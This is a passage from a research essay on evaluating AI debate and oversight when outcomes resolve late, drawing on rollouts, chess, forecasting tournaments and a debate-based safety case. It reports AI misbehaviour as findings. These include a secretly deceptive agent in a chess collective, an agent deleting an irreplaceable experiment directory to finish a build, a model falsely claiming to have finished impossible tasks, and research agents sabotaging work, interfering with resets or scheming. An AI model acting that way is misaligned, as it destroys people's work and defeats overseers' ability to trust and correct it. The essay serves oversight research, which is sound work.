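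*RESCUE* (2026) uses nearly the same method, without debate, to evaluate monitors that raise an alarm when a robot seems likely to fail. It restores the robot's run at a checkpoint and continues it several times under each possible response. Before interpreting the results, it checks that the state was restored faithfully by switching off random disturbances and confirming that the run continues exactly as the original did. A debate test needs this check too. If restoring the shop's database loses a password, both plans may fail for a reason unrelated to either plan.

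Experimenters can also replay a run to settle a dispute about a single step. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with agents that search for documents. It removes one document from the search results, keeps everything before that step identical and replays the rest. It attributes any change in the agent's behavior to the missing document. That inference is safe only if the agent's random choices also stay the same. Otherwise, experimenters need many replays with the document and many without it.

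The step at which experimenters stop a run matters a great deal. In *PIVOT* (2026), researchers took failed runs by a small model in five environments, including box-pushing puzzles and navigation, and let the model retry from the step that a solver had identified as decisive. When the model retried from one step later, the gains from retrying fell sharply in all five environments. Experimenters who stop runs too late may find that both plans nearly always fail, which leaves the debaters nothing to decide. A few trial rollouts before the debate would reveal this. However, a test built only from close decisions provides little evidence about typical ones.

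The agent carrying out the rollouts should not read the debate. If a debater points out a bug in the script and the agent then fixes it, plan A will do better than it would have with the script as it stood at the verdict. Whether reading the debate helps the agent is worth testing separately.

The debaters also need to know which agent will carry out the plans, including both its model and the software that manages its tools, memory and retries. Plan B may beat plan A with one version of that software and lose with another. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes it as an open problem how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the software.

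### How many rollouts it takes

Suppose plan A succeeds 60% of the time and plan B 50%. If the experimenters run each plan once, there are four possible results:

| Result | Chance |
|---|---|
| A succeeds and B fails | 30% |
| B succeeds and A fails | 20% |
| Both succeed | 30% |
| Both fail | 20% |

Half the time, the two runs don't separate the plans at all. Another 20% of the time, they favour the worse plan.

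If the plans succeed at rates *p* and *q*, telling the plans apart takes about 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)² rollouts of each, with the same risks of error as in the earlier formula for forecasting questions. For plans A and B, that is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 rollouts per plan.

| Success rates | Rollouts per plan |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 |
| 60% and 40% | 95 |
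| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,531 |

At $2 per rollout, settling one choice between plans that succeed 60% and 50% of the time would cost about $1,540. But the aim is to measure the judge, and for that the experimenters don't have to settle every choice. Suppose every decision is between two such plans, and the judge picks the better one 80% of the time. The plans the judge picks will then succeed 6 percentage points more often, on average, than the ones the judge rejects. The experimenters can distinguish this judge from one who picks at random in several ways:

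| Rollouts per plan | Decisions debated | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,080 | 2,160 |
| 10 | 121 | 2,420 |
| 385 | 17 | 13,090 |

Ten rollouts per plan looks like a good compromise when people judge the debates, since it needs about a ninth as many debates as one rollout per plan and only slightly more computing. Comparing debate with consultancy would take more decisions, because two judges who both do better than chance differ less in accuracy from each other than from a coin toss. However, experimenters can use the same rollouts to score every condition, since a plan's chance of success doesn't depend on who judged it.

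In a simulation, experimenters can also test both plans against the same random events, such as the same customers arriving on the same days. If this produces a correlation of 0.5 between the two plans' results, the number of rollouts needed per plan falls from 385 to about 193. The reduction will probably be smaller for AI agents working on open-ended tasks, because two runs soon diverge too far to share many random events.

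Small numbers of rollouts can be misleading. If a plan works half the time, three rollouts will all succeed one time in eight. *RESCUE* uses a low estimate of success when it has few rollouts, so that a few lucky ones don't make a hopeless situation look recoverable. That makes sense for deciding whether to intervene, but it would penalise a judge who gave the correct probability. To score stated probabilities, experimenters should use the plain share of successes.

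Rollouts are also an alternative to debate. *TSR* (2026) scores an agent's unfinished runs during training by continuing them to the end many times, and notes the extra computing this requires. Someone who can simulate a decision with little computing could show the judge twenty rollouts and skip the debate. Debate is still worth testing where rollouts are available, to learn how it might perform where they aren't.

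### Board games with an engine as referee

In chess, experimenters can often do without rollouts. Chess engines play far better than any person and score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so they can compare two moves within seconds. *Chess as a testing grounds for the oracle approach to AI safety* (Miller, 2021) proposed building some AI chess advisers that help the player and others that try to make the player lose. The player would not know which kind was giving the advice.

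Volunteers tried something similar in informal games they called deception chess. In each of two games, a weak player faced a computer while advised by three stronger players, one honest and two secretly trying to make the player lose. In the first game, the player won but was 70% confident at the end that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. The deceivers had given mostly good advice early on to gain trust, and the computer had made several mistakes. In the second game, a beginner who was short of time captured a piece on a deceiver's advice, although the honest adviser insisted it was a blunder. The beginner went on to lose.

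Two games are too few to measure how well people detect bad advice. But the first shows that a good outcome doesn't mean the judge trusted the right adviser.

In another informal exercise, closer to debate, a chess player wrote the arguments of two imaginary AIs, one honest and one deceptive, for rival moves in the same position, and answered readers' questions as both. One reader questioned both AIs at length and chose the deceptive one's move with 75% confidence. An engine put the player about two pawns ahead after the honest AI's move and two pawns behind after the deceptive one's. The reader had asked about several possible replies to the bad move, but not the one that refuted it. A test with real debaters could measure how often an honest opponent points out such a reply, and whether the judge then understands why it matters.

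Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, used a chess engine to measure the damage from deception. Four AI agents discussed four candidate moves each turn and chose one by vote. Over 20 games, they finished with a median advantage of 198 centipawns. When one agent secretly argued for weak moves, the group finished 116 centipawns behind. When one agent was instead replaced with an honest but weak player, the group finished 91 ahead, so most of the damage came from deception rather than poor play. A debate test could use the same weak but honest player as a control, although the agents in this study voted among themselves and had no separate judge.

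An engine's score is based on strong play for the rest of the game, so a sacrifice that wins for the engine may lose for a beginner who doesn't know how to follow it up. If the test is about advice, it is better to score each position by having players of the judge's strength finish the game. Experimenters also have to limit how far the debaters can analyse, because two strong players with enough time can work through the likely continuations in front of the judge, which nobody can do with a business plan.

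### Simulated businesses and real tasks

A simulated business adds chance and slow consequences. For example, an agent might run a shop for a simulated year, with debaters arguing in October over whether to borrow money for extra Christmas stock. The program can draw new customers for every rollout and calculate the profit exactly. A strategy game adds opponents who react and hide information. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tests oversight with four games, including debate and wargames, but these two are separate, so it does not test whether a debate helps a judge choose between war plans.

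Software and research tasks are more realistic, but their outcomes are less reliable. Faulty code can pass tests, and an analysis can give the right answer for the wrong reason. These tasks are also harder to rewind. Restoring an agent's files won't recall an email it has sent, so experimenters have to replace outside services with copies they can reset.

| Setting | Realism | Cost of a rollout | Quality of outcomes |
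|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with an engine | Low | Very low | Near perfect, assuming strong play |
| Simulated business or strategy game | Moderate | Low to moderate | Exact, but only under the simulator's rules |
| Software or research task | High | High | Depends on tests that can miss flaws |

Chess is a good way to test whether the debaters and the judge can do their jobs at all. A team that wants to know whether debate would help supervise working agents will eventually need to test it on real tasks, even if it can run far fewer of them.

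In both chess and software, experimenters can let one debater choose the plan it will defend. Elasky and colleagues mention an earlier format in which one debater picks its position and the other has to oppose it. Experimenters could use rollouts to see whether a model starts to choose plans that sound convincing but fail late.

### Finding mistakes in long runs

A judge deciding whether an agent is on course must first understand what it has done so far. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI models do this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 real runs by agents repairing software, working in a computer terminal or analysing biological data. For each run, two people independently looked for the agent's first mistake, and a third settled disagreements. These reviewers judged every step by what the agent could have known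 at the time. That standard suits a debate test because it separates bad decisions from reasonable ones that turned out badly.

After a first mistake, agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time. They recovered much more often in software repair (72%) than in terminal tasks (19%), probably because failing tests alerted them to the problem and passing tests confirmed the repair. The researchers describe the recovery figures as directional because they come from smaller samples. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a judge who checks only that step would miss most of these failures.

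The researchers released 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six AI models to find the first mistake in each failed run. They also measured how well the models could tell failed runs from correct ones, using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures a model catches with the share of the runs it calls failures that did fail. The table also shows the F1 score a model would get by calling every run a failure.

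| | Software | Terminal | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mistake located exactly, best model | 26.8% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| F1 for detecting failed runs, best model | 69.9% | 88.2% | 80.0% |
| F1 from calling every run a failure | 67.5% | 85.7% | 54.3% |

Rahman, Kim and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to tell whether a run failed than where it failed. This is much less convincing for software and terminal tasks, where the last row shows that the best model barely beats a judge that marks every run as failed. On software, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures but also flagged about 55% of the correct runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures. The biology runs were much shorter, averaging about 10 steps, and only 38 of them had failed. The leading labs have since released stronger models, so the best scores today are probably higher.

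About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up through several weak decisions. Debaters asked to name the decisive step would have no right answer in these runs. Asking whether the run will succeed, and letting the debaters discuss particular steps as evidence, is safer.

The researchers also trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes, and used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On 89 terminal tasks, this raised the success rate from 81.8%, for a single attempt by a leading agent, to 90.2%, a gain of only seven or eight tasks. Even so, debate should have to beat a trained checker like Scout, since the checker takes much less compute than two debaters and a judge.

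Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduced AgentMonBench, which tests whether AI models notice agents' decisions that a user would want to check. It has three sets of 100 cases:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers removed requirements from a task description. The model has to find where the code settles something that the description now leaves open.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program that contradict its documentation but pass the existing tests.
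- In FeedbackTrace, they cut records of real programming sessions just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The later objection supplies the answer.

FeedbackTrace is already close to a delayed-resolution test. Given the plain record, the eight models pointed to at least one of the right passages in 34% to 55% of cases. Grouping related evidence before the model read it raised this to 37% to 61%. For three of the models, the average success rate with the plain record fell from 67% on the shortest third of records to 42% on the longest third.

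A debate test could use the same records, with one debater arguing that the user will object to the agent's work and the other arguing that they won't. The test would also need sessions that ended without an objection. But users object only to what they notice, so "no objection" is a provisional label that may change if the user notices a problem later.

Other work suggests that judges struggle with long records. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that AI judges were much less accurate on agents' runs longer than about 32,000 tokens (word fragments), where several did worse than chance. Judges also often excused a safety violation at the end of a run if the agent had behaved well until then. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) found that models could recognise useful actions they had overlooked when doing the task themselves, but only if they saw the whole run and had to say whether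 each action helped. A judge who rules at step 60 can't see the rest of the run, so results on finished runs probably overstate how well judges would do partway through.

None of these studies used debate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank methods of overseeing agents in real use. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have scored a debate judge's verdicts against rollouts started from the point of decision.

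Debate could plausibly help with long records, because a debater can point the judge to the one step that matters and quote it. Part of that benefit would come from the quotation alone, as in the story experiments. Experiments should therefore include a condition in which the judge sees the passages the debaters chose but not their arguments.

### Plans that people carry out only once

Nobody can reset a town and try a different policy, so the closest substitute is a randomised trial. Suppose a government randomly assigns 40 towns to offer either job training to unemployed people or a wage subsidy to employers. The trial has finished, but its results are unpublished. Two debaters read the trial's plan and argue over which policy raised employment more. The judge gives a probability that it was job training, and the experimenters then reveal the results.

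Trials are useful material for debate because they involve real people and institutions, the researchers have usually written down in advance what they will measure, and they measure the results of both policies. People also tend to run trials when they don't know which option is better, so the debaters should have something to argue about. As with the hospitals, however, the results are averages and may not hold for a particular town.

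A trial can also favour the wrong option by chance. If one treatment helps 60% of people and the other 50%, a trial with 100 people in each group will put the worse treatment ahead about 7% of the time. The judge should therefore forecast the trial's reported result, given the trial's size, and not just say which policy is better. The judge should also forecast the size of the difference. Many trials find little or no effect, so a judge who always predicts "no clear difference" could otherwise score well without listening to the debate.

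The experimenters should choose trials before the results are ready. If they ask researchers for old unpublished results instead, they may collect mostly disappointing ones, because researchers have less reason to publish those. They also have to search for leaks in conference talks, press interviews and early drafts. Even the fact that a trial continued can be a clue, since organisers sometimes stop a trial early when one treatment is clearly harmful.

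In a natural experiment, events divide people into comparable groups without a researcher assigning them. For example, a school with too many applicants may admit children by lottery, or a new rule may apply on only one side of a border. Lotteries are nearly as good as trials. In the border case, analysts have to assume that the two sides would otherwise have developed alike, and different analysts may reach different answers from the same data. Experimenters should use such cases only if someone has fixed the method of analysis before the debate. Otherwise a debater may be right about the policy but lose because of the analyst's choices.

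Websites and apps offer far more material. Companies routinely show different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and get results within weeks. They often keep these results private, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. A company could run hundreds of debates on its own experiments. The decisions are mostly small, but the debates would at least show whether judges can predict how people respond to a change.

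### How these tests can mislead

Debaters can win by knowing the simulator instead of the subject. Suppose customers in a simulated shop keep coming even when the shelves are always empty. A debater who knows this can recommend keeping almost no stock, and the plan will succeed in the rollouts. More rollouts won't expose the problem, because they all follow the same faulty rule. To catch it, experimenters can rerun winning plans in a second simulator written by someone else, and check the debates for arguments that would make no sense to a real shopkeeper. Similarly, a plan that beats one computer opponent may rely on a mistake that only that opponent makes.

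An agent can also do serious damage in a run that counts as a success. In one run that Rahman, Kim and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted a large directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the project, and the benchmark counted the run as a success. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, though this total is uncertain because two AI judges disagreed considerably about which actions were unsafe. None of the 65 was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. A simple keyword search would have missed 77% of them.

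If experimenters score rollouts only by whether the agent finished the task, a judge who correctly rejects a plan because it deletes a directory will lose points when that plan finishes the task. Experimenters should therefore compare the files, accounts and services before and after each rollout, and score damage separately from success. They should also tell the debaters that damage counts, or the debater arguing against the plan will have no reason to mention it.

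The end of a run is usually an arbitrary place to stop counting gains and losses. Suppose a shop can save $100 a week by not servicing its freezer. The freezer never fails in the first ten weeks, but without servicing it has a 50% chance of failing by week 20, and a failure would cost $6,000. After eight weeks, the shop that skips servicing is $800 ahead in every rollout. After 20 weeks, it has saved $2,000 but its expected repair cost is $3,000, so it is $1,000 behind on average. A test that stops at week eight would consistently reward the judge for choosing the worse plan.

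Experimenters can score each rollout at several points, such as 8, 20 and 50 weeks, and report whether the better plan changes. If it does, the judge needs to know which date counts. Even the longest rollout will end before some problems have had their full effect, so the experimenters should also check for problems that remain at the end, such as debts, missing backups and overdue repairs. Someone who hasn't seen the verdict should estimate how much these matter, because that estimate is another prediction.

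## What to do when the outcome comes too late

Some claims take longer to resolve than any experiment can last. Examples are the claims that a dam will hold for 80 years and that a method for keeping AI systems honest will work on models nobody will train until the 2030s. To find out whether debate helps with such claims, experimenters can test it on similar claims that resolve sooner and extrapolate. They can also score the judge against something other than the outcome.

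### Extrapolating from shorter horizons

Suppose the claims are about whether large construction projects will finish on time. Experimenters could hold four debates about each project, set a week, a month, six months and two years before its deadline. Each debate would have a new judge and use only documents from before its date. The table shows invented Brier scores for the judges.

| Horizon | Judge alone | After debate | Improvement |
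|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| One month | 0.170 | 0.136 | 0.034 |
| Six months | 0.200 | 0.173 | 0.027 |
| Two years | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.021 |

Here the improvement falls by about 0.006 each time the horizon grows fourfold. If that continued, debate would still improve the score by about 0.015 at eight years. But on a straight line through the last two rows, the improvement reaches zero after a little over seven years. That line fits the earlier rows badly, but the pattern that does fit them may not hold beyond two years.

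Real results would also be noisier. If the differences in score have a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the earlier examples, telling an improvement of 0.04 from one of 0.02 takes about 2,450 independent questions at each horizon. Debating the same projects at every horizon should reduce that number, because luck affects all of a project's scores similarly.

Debate's improvement may shrink at longer horizons because there is less to gain, rather than because debate is working less well. Suppose the best available forecaster scores 0.060 at one week and 0.178 at two years. Debate then closes half the gap between the unaided judge and that forecaster at both horizons, although the improvement is almost twice as large at one week. Experimenters should report both the improvement and the share of the gap that debate closes.

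Using past projects avoids the wait for outcomes, but leakage is harder to prevent at long horizons. Even if a model's training data doesn't show whether a project finished on time, it may show that the contractor went bankrupt halfway through. So for the longest horizon, experimenters must either use models whose training ended more than two years ago or start live debates and wait.

#### What could break the trend

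The evidence available to debaters changes as the horizon grows. A week before a bridge is due to open, they can quote inspection certificates. Two years before, they have a schedule and the contractor's record. If the question is whether the bridge will last 60 years, they have to rely on theories about corrosion and traffic. Experimenters can get some idea of how this affects debate by looking separately at the two-year debates in which neither side had direct evidence. If debate helped only when there was direct evidence, its benefit will probably disappear at longer horizons.

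The causes of failure change too as the horizon lengthens. Bad weather and late deliveries can delay a bridge's opening, but they are little help in predicting how it will age. No two-year experiment will include a bridge that fails after 40 years of corrosion, however many bridges it covers. Before extrapolating, experimenters should list the ways the long-range claim could prove false and check which of them could have happened within the horizons they tested.

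Debaters may also behave differently when they expect nobody to check. A model could learn to be less careful with claims about 2080 than with claims that resolve next month. To test this, experimenters can give debaters the same claim and documents, tell half of them that someone will publish the outcome in a month, and tell the other half that nobody will ever check it. They can then count each half's false statements about the documents without waiting for the outcome. However, both halves may behave well if the models recognise that they are being tested.

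### People arguing about the distant future

People may show something like this last effect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by being wrong. That is plausible, but someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would produce the same pattern.

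The tournament also provides some of the best evidence on whether argument changes minds about distant outcomes. Participants discussed their forecasts for four months and could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Several participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format, describing slow written exchanges and teams of mostly anonymous strangers.

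The Forecasting Research Institute's next project dealt with many of these complaints. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks in 2023 when 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read background material, talked by video and tried to work out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of even this small movement came from outside events rather than argument. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out.

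Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms from AI. One group gave 40% and the other 30%, so their disagreement about 2100 was partly about timing.

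Scientists who work with their critics seem to change their minds more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. But these scientists often had results from studies they had run together, while people arguing about 2100 had none.

Neither forecasting project had a judge. People who already hold a strong view may be harder to persuade than someone hearing the arguments for the first time, so these projects are weak evidence that an AI debate would fail to persuade its judge. They are better evidence that people's prior beliefs affect which arguments they accept. A test of long-range claims should therefore include some judges who start on each side, as the COVID-19 experiment did.

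#### Whether short-range accuracy identified the better camp

If either superforecasters or experts had predicted the near future better than the other group, their views on 2100 might deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found the two groups about equally accurate on the first 38 questions to resolve, out of the tournament's 172. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

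The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. Across four measures, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. For example, experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This counts somewhat in the experts' favour, but all four results came from the same surge in AI progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can also still misjudge how dangerous it will be.

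The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. Until then, there is little reason to assume that a judge who does well on two-year questions will do well on questions about 2100.

### Scoring a judge without the outcome

When the outcome comes too late, a team can use one of several substitutes. It can test each one on claims that resolve within a few months by using it to compare debate with consultancy, then repeating the comparison with the real outcomes. If a substitute often gives the wrong winner on claims that resolve in six months, it is unlikely to do better on claims that take 60 years.

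#### Consistency checks

Probabilities must be consistent with each other even when nobody knows the outcome. Suppose a judge hears a debate about a dam and gives a 30% chance that it will fail by 2040. A fresh copy of the same judge hears another debate about the dam and gives a 20% chance that it will fail by 2060. At least one answer must be wrong, because a dam that fails by 2040 has also failed by 2060.

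The size of the mistake is the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. For example, the trader could sell the judge a contract for 30 cents that pays $1 if the dam fails by 2040, and buy one from the judge for 20 cents that pays $1 if the dam fails by 2060. The trader owes $1 only if the dam fails by 2040, and in that case the 2060 contract also pays the trader $1. The trader therefore keeps at least the 10-cent difference in price.

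Experimenters can also reword the question and see whether the answer changes. A public survey connected with the persuasion tournament failed this check. People's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages, as readers pointed out in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

A judge's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. If dams of a certain type have a 0.1% chance of failing each year, about 2% fail within 20 years and 4% within 40. A judge who believes the annual chance is 1% will say 18% and 33%. Those answers are just as consistent, so the check can't detect the error.

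#### Indicators that both debaters accept

Debaters can agree in advance on an early event that would change their minds. Suppose Alice gives a new sea wall a 90% chance of lasting 50 years and Bob gives it 40%. They agree to measure whether it sinks by more than two centimetres in its first three years.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the wall sinks | 10% | 60% |
| Chance it lasts 50 years, if it sinks | 45% | 20% |
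| Chance it lasts 50 years, if it doesn't sink | 95% | 70% |

Whatever happens, the gap between them will narrow from 50 percentage points to 25. The judge can give a probability that the wall will sink, and the experimenters can score it after three years.

This works because Alice and Bob disagree about the indicator. If they both gave the wall the same chance of sinking, the average gap between them after three years would still be 50 points, as long as Alice remained the more optimistic. Each debater's later beliefs have to average out to their present belief, so an event to which they give the same probability won't narrow the gap on average. Debaters should look for early events to which they give very different probabilities.

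Such events may be hard to find. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The questions that mattered most to each group also mostly differed. Sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of harmful behaviour, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research.

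The main weakness is that nobody tests the link between the indicator and the outcome. For example, a wall that hasn't sunk after three years may still crack within thirty. Requiring both sides to agree on the indicator can make this worse, because the one they accept may have little to do with their real disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test peripheral points.

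#### Predicting a better-informed panel

Experimenters can also score a judge on how well it predicts what a better-informed panel would say. Suppose judges hear 500 debates about dams. The experimenters choose 25 at random and give three engineers a week to study each dam with every available document. They then score each judge on how close its probabilities are to the engineers' average. Because the judges don't know which dams the engineers will study, they have a reason to predict the panel's answer in all 500 debates.

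*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses a related method in which forecasters predict one another's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives the example of several teams, each trying to guess what the others will say. If they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose. *Reciprocal Scoring* reports a randomised experiment in which people who used this method were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends the method for long-range scenarios and for judging which policies would reduce a risk.

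The experiment could compare accuracy only on questions that had answers. On the others, a mistake shared by the whole panel can go uncorrected. Suppose every engineer on the panel believes that the concrete in a dam lasts a century, and one debater shows from new measurements that it doesn't. The judge now thinks the dam has a 60% chance of failing, but knows the panel will say 10%. If the score is the squared difference from the panel's estimate, the judge gets a penalty of 0.25 for reporting 60% and could avoid it by reporting 10%. The panel could read the debate too, but a misleading debater might then fool both the panel and the judge.

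In the persuasion tournament, people who were good at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Good judgment may lead to lower estimates, or people who hold common opinions may find those opinions easier to predict.

#### Markets that close without an outcome

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the outcome with a later participant's forecast. People state probabilities one after another, and after each forecast the market has a fixed chance of closing, such as 10%. The final forecast determines what nearly all the earlier participants earn. For debate, the participants could be a series of judges, each of whom has heard one more round than the previous judge.

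If someone says *p* and the final forecast is *q*, the reward is *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Suppose a participant thinks a dam has a 60% chance of lasting until 2060. A later participant will see an inspection report and then say either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. The average of those two forecasts is 60%, so saying 60% gives the first participant the best expected reward. Honest forecasts therefore earn the highest expected reward, as long as the later participants are honest and know at least as much.

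If a market pays traders according to its own closing price, they may all settle on the same number for no good reason. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes such a market as a bubble without a fundamental value. If traders expect the price to end at 80%, they make money by buying at 70%, whatever condition the dam is in. The paper also mentions a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices instead. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so their accuracy is no evidence that a market works without that expectation.

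Unlike an ordinary market, Srinivasan and colleagues' design relies on later participants knowing more. That protection is weak if the participants are copies of one AI model, because the copies could all arrive at the same wrong forecast without communicating.

### A safety case that relies on debate

None of these substitutes shows whether acting on the judge's verdicts would be safe. Developers who want to rely on debate need a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. For debate, the safety case must argue that the remaining mistakes won't cause a disaster.

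Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works on a question for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in an offline data centre. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger that Buhl and colleagues examine is sabotage, such as a paper with false results. Their case needs the following:

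- **Reliable human input.** The human judgments that settle debates must not contain large systematic errors. Random errors should average out during training.
- **A bounded error rate.** Once the model has learned to play the debate game nearly as well as possible, it must give wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
- **Continued training.** The agent's work remains subject to debate while the company uses it, and developers keep retraining it on the verdicts so that the error rate doesn't rise.
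- **A tolerant setting.** Even if each error does as much harm as possible, there must be too few errors to cause an unacceptable result.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind. To establish the error rate, developers would need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as an impractically long process that considers every possible argument, and that this process is usually right. They would also need to show that the model isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward, and there is no reliable way to show this yet.

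Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are harmful, so a run contains one harmful action on average. If sabotage requires five harmful actions and errors are independent, the chance of reaching five in a run is about 0.4%. The reset matters because the chance is about 97% if harmful actions can add up over ten runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the reset, or might spread sabotage over a long period through statements that are misleading but not false.

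#### What late or permanent errors do to it

Late detection and irreversibility are separate problems, and they weaken the safety case in different ways. A mistake in an archive can go unnoticed for years and still be easy to fix, while the deletion of an archive with no backup can be obvious within seconds and impossible to undo.

| Part of the case | If errors surface after years | If errors cannot be undone |
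|---|---|---|
| Reliable human input | Developers can't measure judges' accuracy on these claims in time | One blind spot may be enough for a disaster |
| Bounded error rate | Real errors may exceed the rate that developers measure | Even a very low rate may be too high |
| Continued training | Verdicts may keep rewarding flaws that nobody can see yet | Retraining comes after the damage |
| Tolerant setting | Errors build up before anyone notices them | The assumption is false |

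Buhl and colleagues discuss irreversible harm directly, saying that the last two parts of the case fail where a few errors can do great damage. The entries about delay follow from how the parts work. For instance, Buhl and colleagues suggest estimating judges' errors in areas such as mathematics, where answers are available, but warn that the estimate may not carry over to areas without them.

Their bound on total harm also shows why retraining more often doesn't solve the problem of delay. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the delay before retraining, *T* the number of decisions and ε′ the error rate that remains after training. The total harm is at most roughly proportional to ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*. Retraining more often reduces *k*, which shrinks only the first term. Flaws that win debates and come to light only later belong in the second term, because retraining on the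 verdicts would reward them again. If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

Buhl and colleagues propose debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. If a flawed paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate, it has only a 0.03% chance of passing five independent ones. But extra debates, like extra judges, can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet, so if only later evidence would reveal the flaw, the paper may pass all five.

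Where errors are more dangerous, Buhl and colleagues hope to run debates on many possible actions before the agent takes any of them. They also think that a model with a proven low error rate might be trustworthy more generally. They are far from confident in either idea. For now, they suggest using early systems for alignment research under tight restrictions, where individual mistakes do limited harm.

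### Alignment research and claims that nobody can check

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), three of whom had earlier worked on the safety case, explain why that research could itself go wrong. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the work of making the next generation of AI safe. At each stage, the agents and human researchers estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor.

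The claim that a new model isn't scheming may be proved false only later. Researchers can't safely put the model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from it about the new one. Bowkis and colleagues call such work a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear standard of success and human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Researchers in other sciences also make bad judgments, but later experiments often correct them. Here the correction could come after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

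Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get worse when AI agents do the research, even if the agents aren't scheming. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as choosing a file name that lets a model know it is being tested for scheming. Some dishonesty is already easy to find. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. They worry instead about errors on harder tasks, where nobody can say what a correct answer would look like.

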